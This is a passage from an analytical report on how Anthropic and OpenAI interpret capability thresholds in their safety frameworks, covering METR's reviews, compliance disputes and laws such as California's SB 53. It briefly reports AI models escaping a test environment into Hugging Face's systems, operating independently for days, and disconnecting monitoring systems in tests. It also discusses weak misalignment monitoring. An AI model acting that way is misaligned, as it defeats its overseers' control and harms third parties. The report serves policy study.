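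*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged the Risk Report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. They were also not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

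A low-risk rating based on that reasoning is a poor guide to the next model, because the argument that a model is not yet capable enough to be dangerous weakens with every improvement. If the rating instead relied on effective monitoring to catch dangerous behavior, a similar argument might work for the model's successor.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could again veto or redact the review, and did neither. From that report, the reviewers could judge whether calling the risk "low" was reasonable in August, but they had little basis for deciding whether the risk had grown since February or Anthropic had underestimated it in February.

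### A disagreement about the threshold itself

Two weeks later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the automated research threshold, which it described as an early warning. Anthropic had determined in August that they had not. A company can misjudge whether a model has crossed a threshold even when it is right about the danger, and most earlier reviews could not show this because they concentrated on the danger.

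Anthropic said publicly that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the Risk Report. There, the company put its central estimate just below a factor of two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that it was plausible the overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

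The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but it was a poor guide for later decisions. Readers could reasonably infer that the July models were some way below the threshold, when Anthropic's own estimate put them almost on it. Anthropic admitted publicly that it had become less confident, but readers could not learn from that how close the estimate was to the threshold.

The private estimate also weakens the case that Anthropic's July revision of the threshold made no difference. Based on the public account, the models seemed to fall short under both the April and July wordings. But if the true acceleration was slightly above twofold, they might have met the April wording and still missed the July one, which adds a comparison with the fastest progress in Anthropic's past. Neither METR's published verdict nor Anthropic's finding settles whether that was the case.

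In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that it had already met the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote in her own name, and she had not worked on its investigation or seen the unredacted results. She relied on METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was probably the main reason they were still improving at that pace.

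Her conclusion is plausible, but it depends on how one reads the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty around METR's estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, a range that extends well below and above a doubling. He also reports that METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest pace it has sustained without significant help from AI. Suppose a capability index rose by 10 points a year in METR's baseline period and now rises by 20. That is double METR's baseline, but if Anthropic had once sustained 12 points a year without significant help from AI, the index would have to rise by 24 points a year to meet the threshold.

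What the index measures raises a similar difficulty. Brinsa notes that most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. But the threshold refers to "aggregate capabilities", and Anthropic itself has argued, when assessing biology, that AI does better on well-specified tasks than in real work. Someone has to decide whether progress on these tasks is a fair measure of progress in aggregate capabilities.

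Even "twice as fast" needs a definition, because doubling researchers' productivity does not double overall progress. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, and computing power stays fixed, labour has to grow by the square of the speedup, so making algorithms improve three times as fast takes nine times as much labour.

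METR had far better access for this work than in May, including internal benchmark scores, computing figures and interviews with staff, but readers saw less of the important evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and list important evidence it was not allowed to discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders therefore have a second opinion on the threshold but cannot apply most of the reasoning behind it to the next model.

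### Why separate reviews can miss an inconsistency

None of these reviewers appears to have systematically compared a determination with earlier ones under the same threshold. METR's November work came closest, because it compared Anthropic's progress in two periods, rather than two decisions, and also compared the public explanation with the private one.

In the hypothetical trial, a developer decides that its first model gives significant help because it triples the number of successful graduates, from 10 to 30. Its second model raises the number from 10 to 32, but the developer decides that this is not significant because most graduates still fail. Two reviewers who each saw only one decision could both truthfully report that the developer had interpreted its threshold reasonably. Only someone who read both decisions would see that they contradict each other.

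To find such a contradiction, a reviewer would need the exact wording in force at each decision, the reason the company gave, and results for both models on the same tests. If the company had replaced its tests, it would have to run the older model on the new ones or the newer model on the old ones, as OpenAI did with Astra. If it had changed the threshold, the reviewer would have to apply both wordings to both models. For CB-2, the reviewer would check whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the April 2026 threshold and whether Mythos Preview fell short of the May one. The reviewer would also need the private explanations, since the public account of the August finding on automated research left out how close it was.

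Giving reviewers access to internal documents would not be enough by itself. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. If a developer never says how much help from a model counts as significant, a reviewer who reads every internal document still has no earlier interpretation to compare with the new one.

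METR is well placed to attempt this comparison because it has reviewed Anthropic's account of automated research in two successive Risk Reports. In May it criticised the company for overlooking acceleration, and in August Anthropic based its finding on acceleration. The review may not have caused the change, since Anthropic had already defined acceleration more fully in April, but a reviewer who returns to the same threshold can see that the reasoning has shifted.

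Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its November disagreement with Anthropic is evidence that these ties do not prevent it from reaching unwelcome conclusions, but does not address the point about authority. If METR found that Anthropic had abandoned an earlier interpretation without saying so, it could publish that finding, subject to redactions, but could not make the company return to that interpretation or explain the new one.

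## Disputes over compliance and the legal force of published decisions

External reviewers can report that a company has abandoned an interpretation of its framework, but they can't make the company keep to it. People who accuse a developer of breaking its own framework are trying to make it keep to its earlier interpretation, usually by quoting what it has published. Since January 2026, California has been able to seek penalties from large developers that don't follow their frameworks, so these disputes can also have legal consequences.

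### Anthropic's list of its own lapses

When Anthropic replaced the first version of its RSP in October 2024, it listed four ways in which it had not followed the letter of the old one. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the required safety margin, meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

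The fourth lapse concerned the meaning of a clause. The old policy named placeholder tasks for testing how well a model could work on its own. Anthropic replaced them with tests that it thought better represented work taking an expert two to eight hours, but did not amend the policy. It conceded that the policy "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update".

Anthropic listed the episode when it could have adopted the convenient reading and said nothing. In doing so, it accepted that a reader might fairly hold it to the stricter reading, though it never said this reading was correct. It also promised to clarify ambiguities proactively in future.

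The new policy no longer relied on tests specified in advance, so the same question was unlikely to come up again. Anthropic responded to two of the other lapses similarly, doubling the interval between tests to six months and replacing the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. It had reasons for these changes, such as avoiding rushed work, and it judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk. But Anthropic loosened the rule after three of the four lapses, so admitting them did little to constrain its later decisions.

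### Did a precaution trigger the promise to define ASL-4?

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the level of safeguards above ASL-3, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day Claude Opus 4 came out with ASL-3 safeguards, accused the company of dropping the promise. By then Anthropic had published broad capability thresholds for ASL-4, but not the "warning sign evaluations" it had also promised, which would show that a model was approaching those thresholds.

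Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated. Since October 2024, "ASL" had referred to sets of safeguards, not to models. The changelog for version 2.1 of the policy, dated 31 March 2025, also recorded the end of the promise. Anthropic explained there that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and committed instead to reconsidering all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Its website summary mentioned the new commitment but not the end of the old one.

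A reader of the article's Effective Altruism Forum version, also titled *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, suggested another defence. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 as a precaution, without deciding that Opus 4 needed it, so the reader suggested that the company might not have "reached" ASL-3 and might not technically have broken its promise.

If that argument worked, a developer could avoid every other duty attached to a threshold by applying the safeguards and never deciding whether the model had crossed it. The policy in force in May 2025 counts against the argument, because it required Anthropic to treat a model as having passed a threshold whenever the company could not show that the model was well below it. The purpose of the promise also counts against it, because the model after Opus 4 was equally likely to approach ASL-4 whether Anthropic had called its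 decision a finding or a precaution.

The precaution would therefore have been a weak excuse if the promise had still been in force. But Anthropic had repealed the promise seven weeks earlier, so the company broke no current rule. Critics could fairly complain about the timing of the repeal, but they could not use the old promise to interpret a policy that no longer contained it.

### Mythos Preview and the late risk discussion

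The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, concerned a clause that was in force. Version 3.0 of the RSP took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic first deployed the model internally. The policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model changed the analysis in its Risk Report when the company "publicly" deployed a significantly more capable model. Anthropic also had to do so within 30 days if it determined that a model in internal use could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

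Anthropic published its risk discussion of Mythos on 7 April, when it announced the model. The blog post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this was probably too late under the rule on public deployment, and possibly too late under the rule on internal use.

On 7 April, Anthropic gave eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations access to the model, but did not offer it to the general public. It disclosed that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Yet in the system card, Anthropic cited the rule on releasing a significantly more capable model to explain why it was publishing the discussion. The post infers that Anthropic regarded access for a limited group as public deployment. If so, the post argues, there is no principled reason to count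 the 40 organisations' access but not the launch partners' earlier access.

The best reply, made in the comments, was that "public deployment" most naturally means that a member of the public can use the model, and nobody outside the selected organisations could. On that reading, Anthropic was not required to provide a discussion on either date. The paragraph in the system card might be left over from an earlier card, or from a time when the company planned a general release.

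This reply is convincing as an interpretation of "publicly", but it fits less well with what Anthropic published. In the card, the company paraphrased the rule using "release" instead of "publicly deploy", and in its risk update it wrote that it had earlier "released" the model to a small set of outside customers. If the card gives Anthropic's official interpretation, the duty arose weeks before 7 April. Outsiders can't safely rely on a company's published application of its rule to learn what the rule means if the paragraph was only carelessly drafted.

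Another commenter argued that Anthropic should not benefit from the ambiguity, because it could have written a clearer commitment. Similarly, courts may interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it. No court has applied this principle to a voluntary safety policy, but doing so would give developers a reason to define their terms.

### Is "very low, but higher" a significant risk?

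The rule on internal use raised a different problem. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". If the chance of a catastrophe had risen from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, for example, the risk would have tripled, which sounds significant, but the absolute increase would be only 2 in 100,000.

The post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether the rule applied, and Claude said it probably did. Claude argued that the words "above and beyond" already include the comparison with public models, so a low total doesn't stop the rule from applying. It also cited Anthropic's admission that the company had not known how much risk the model posed when first deploying it internally. The author was less sure, because "significant" could refer to the absolute size of the increase, and noted that a long analysis of possible dangers doesn't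 show that the danger is large. The text supports either view, and Anthropic had not published an earlier decision that settled the question.

A gap in the timing rule mattered even more. The 30 days began when Anthropic *determined* that the model could pose such risks, but the policy set no deadline for that determination. If Anthropic had made it on the day of deployment, the discussion would have been due on about 25 March. Anthropic could have extended the deadline by making the determination later, so it would be hard to prove that the company had missed it.

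Anthropic revised the clause in version 3.3 on 26 May, and version 3.4 contains the current wording.

| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A publicly deployed model needs an analysis if | It is significantly more capable than the models in the latest Risk Report | It is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks Anthropic has analysed publicly |
| An internal model needs one if | It could pose "significant risks above and beyond" those of public models | It could pose risks that "significantly exceed" those of every model analysed publicly |
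| Risks that count for internal models | Those linked to any of the four capability thresholds | Misalignment and automated research |
| Deadline for internal models | 30 days after the determination | 30 days after the determination |

The new wording clarifies that the test for an internal model is how far its risk exceeds that of earlier models. But it removes chemical and biological weapons from the rule on internal models and leaves unclear whether tripling a tiny risk is significant. "Publicly deploy" is still undefined, and Anthropic still has no deadline for making its determination.

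In the changelog, Anthropic wrote only that the revision "refines" its approach to these updates. It did not mention Mythos Preview or say whether it had complied with the old clause, although in 2024 it had listed even a three-day delay. The yearly outside review of procedure could determine whether Anthropic complied.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the autonomy condition

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework and California law over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project argued that a High designation required safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI did not appear to have them.

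The accusation depends on one row of a table in which OpenAI sets out the High level for cybersecurity. The safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and adds no further condition. The risks column explains that a model that could get past OpenAI's technical controls might compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. That explanation begins with the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

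OpenAI had raised the issue itself on 5 February, in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and it promised to clarify the wording in future versions. It had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

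The dispute was about whether the stricter requirement applied, since OpenAI did not argue that it had met it. The company had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but the monitoring was not in real time and so could not prevent harm. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the safeguards report described in its framework.

Both sides have reasonable textual arguments. In OpenAI's favour, the safeguards column is headed "risk-specific", so a condition on the risk may carry over to the safeguards. A separate entry requires a misalignment report for a model with long-range autonomy and High capability in any category. If High cyber capability were enough by itself, that entry would add little in cybersecurity.

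The entry would still matter in biology, because the High level there has no misalignment requirement of its own. OpenAI attached that requirement specifically to cybersecurity, which makes sense because a model skilled at hacking is better able to escape its controls. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents did not look ambiguous to him (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The critics' reading of the requirements column is better, although OpenAI's reading of the table as a whole is defensible.

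The evidence on autonomy was also thin. OpenAI admitted that it lacked a robust test and relied on substitutes. In the same system card, it wrote that the model's results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work. OpenAI replied that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model did not demonstrate long-range autonomy.

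OpenAI applied opposite burdens of proof to the two parts of its rule. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out High capability, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of such autonomy. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about capability, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the rule.

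OpenAI's note is still an unusually clear interpretation. It settles a question about the framework and gives a general condition that outsiders can apply to other models. Its weakness is that OpenAI published it with the first model to benefit from it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, and a US court applying *Kisor* would also be wary of a reading adopted for convenience.

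OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny any investigation, and no regulator appears to have ruled publicly on the accusation since.

### Critics use OpenAI's reading against it

Five months later, the critics renewed their challenge, this time citing OpenAI's own interpretation. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was already treating Sol as High in cybersecurity, and the models had reportedly operated independently for days.

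In February, OpenAI had rejected Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston's accusation because the earlier model lacked long-range autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models ...*, quotes Johnston as saying that the models that attacked Hugging Face "clearly" had it, "so where are the safeguards now". OpenAI's narrower reading of its framework now seemed to lead to the same requirement as Johnston's, so he no longer needed to show that the company had misread it.

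This is how a published interpretation can constrain its author. OpenAI could have answered that the models were being tested and that a test isn't a "large-scale internal deployment", but that wouldn't help if staff were also using the same models widely. Instead, OpenAI told Nolan it was reviewing the incident and would publish a technical report.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it now required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol used tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. If the monitoring system raises a top-priority alert and staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

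The new requirement depends on a model's general capability and its access to tools, so OpenAI can apply it without first establishing that the model has long-range autonomy. This is safer than relying on a condition that the company can't measure well. But OpenAI did not say whether the new monitoring satisfies the framework's misalignment requirement, or whether the company still stands by its February reading. OpenAI never had to respond directly to Johnston's argument, which may have been right.

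### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses its capability thresholds, but the law lets the developer choose them. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, so the law now requires developers to publish some threshold decisions that they used to publish voluntarily.

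The Act, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks, and large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Counsel Stack's copy of the same provision includes an exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

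The good-faith exception covers a developer's statements but not its conduct. Suppose a court heard the GPT-5.3-Codex case, treated the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, and preferred the critics' reading. OpenAI's claim to have complied might still be lawful because its interpretation was reasonable, but the exception would not excuse operating without the required safeguards, which would be a separate violation. Publishing an interpretation in advance therefore protects a developer more against a charge of lying than against a charge of breaking its framework.

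SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This resembles the duty in *Fox* to acknowledge and explain a change of policy, but SB 53 has no comparable rule for a developer that starts interpreting the same text differently. Someone could challenge an unannounced change of interpretation only by showing that it led the developer to break the framework or mislead the public.

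New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to come into force in January 2027. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee developers.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories write a safety framework, follow it, and send the regulator a report on each model before release. The public may see only summaries, so the regulator could have a much fuller record of a developer's interpretations than outsiders do.

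| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Public framework | Yes, with limited redactions | Yes, with limited redactions | A summary where necessary |
| Must the developer follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs the Code |
| False statements | Banned, with a good-faith exception | Banned | Fines for giving the regulator misleading information |
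| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover |

Californian legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. They also removed a requirement to publish risk assessments for internal models. Developers now send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office, which keeps them confidential. A developer could therefore explain an internal threshold decision to the state without the public learning how it interpreted the rule.

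### Enforcement so far

No developer appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. Only the attorney general can enforce its civil penalties, so groups such as the Midas Project can complain but can't sue under the Act.

The Hugging Face breach fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Before passing the law, legislators had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily and has since asked California to strengthen the law.

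State officials turned to older laws instead. A group of attorneys general wrote in a letter dated 4 August, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. They cited press reports of earlier warning signs, such as tests in which models had disconnected monitoring systems. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later opened an investigation, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays another Politico report. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Bonta had signed a binding agreement with the company that requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

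Consumer-protection law could cover promises that SB 53 does not. US regulators have long treated a company that breaks its published privacy policy as deceiving its customers, even when no law required the policy. They could make a similar argument about a voluntary safety framework, but they would have to show that the promise was definite enough to mislead people, which is difficult when it depends on words such as "significant". Neither the letter nor the investigation has yet produced a public ruling on what a threshold means.

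### Why Anthropic keeps two frameworks

Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, not the RSP, to comply with SB 53. It published the framework shortly before the law took effect, and it covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. The RSP remains a voluntary policy that describes what the company considers best practice, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it.

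Keeping the RSP separate from the compliance framework is sensible. If every sentence of the RSP were legally binding, Anthropic's lawyers would have a strong reason to remove ambitious goals and candid admissions, and the policy would be harder to revise as the science changed. But the separation also means that the law does less to secure the promises outsiders know best. When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies can't quietly abandon their commitments. Two months later, it removed the central commitment of the RSP. It did so openly, but SB 53's duty to follow a published framework did not protect that commitment, because the RSP was not Anthropic's framework under the Act.

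In a footnote to the RSP, Anthropic also says it does not use the statutory definition of catastrophic risk. It uses the term in its "plain meaning", for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that injured 200 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but fall far short of the examples in the footnote.

The difference makes Anthropic's findings more useful to its opponents than to the company. If Anthropic found a substantial risk of an existential catastrophe, it could hardly deny a material risk of harming more than 50 people. But if it found that catastrophic risk in the RSP's sense was low, that would be much weaker evidence about the risk of smaller disasters, which the statute also covers. Anthropic could not rely on that finding alone to show that it had met its legal duties.

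SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The partners who used Mythos Preview for defensive security work might count as third parties under that definition, even if their access was not "public deployment" under the RSP. A judge's ruling on the statutory term would not settle what Anthropic meant by "public deployment".

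RSP determinations still have some legal uses. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers more than the compliance framework, so it could apply to a system card or Risk Report. US courts generally allow a company's own statements as evidence against it. If someone used a Claude model to make a weapon, Anthropic's September 2026 statement that "we judge" the model to have CB-1 capabilities could help show that it had foreseen the danger. The company's earlier statement that it could not be confident either way would be weaker evidence of what the model could do, but it would still show that Anthropic knew of the possibility.

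If courts treated every precautionary determination as an admission that the model was dangerous, developers would have a reason to stop taking precautions or stop publishing them. US evidence law limits the use of repairs made after an accident as proof of earlier fault, partly to avoid discouraging repairs. That rule doesn't cover safeguards that a developer put in place before any harm occurred.

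OpenAI also has a separate compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. But the document's wording is much closer to that of OpenAI's voluntary policy. For cyberattacks, Tier 3 repeats the policy's Critical threshold almost word for word, and Tier 2 closely follows the High threshold. OpenAI could therefore hardly argue that Astra meets the Critical threshold but not Tier 3. A court interpreting "without human intervention" in the compliance document could also look at how OpenAI applied the same phrase when it tested Astra.

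OpenAI states in its framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, and gives this as an example of a safety margin. Critics could cite that passage if OpenAI treated a future model as below a threshold without being able to rule out that it had crossed it.

The part of the Preparedness Framework that caused the February dispute did not carry over in the same way. The tiers for cyberattacks don't specify safeguards against misalignment. The section on mitigations requires OpenAI only to keep the remaining risk within "acceptable levels", and the framework covers internal deployment only in some cases. Anyone who repeated the Midas Project's accusation under this framework would have to rely on much vaguer wording.
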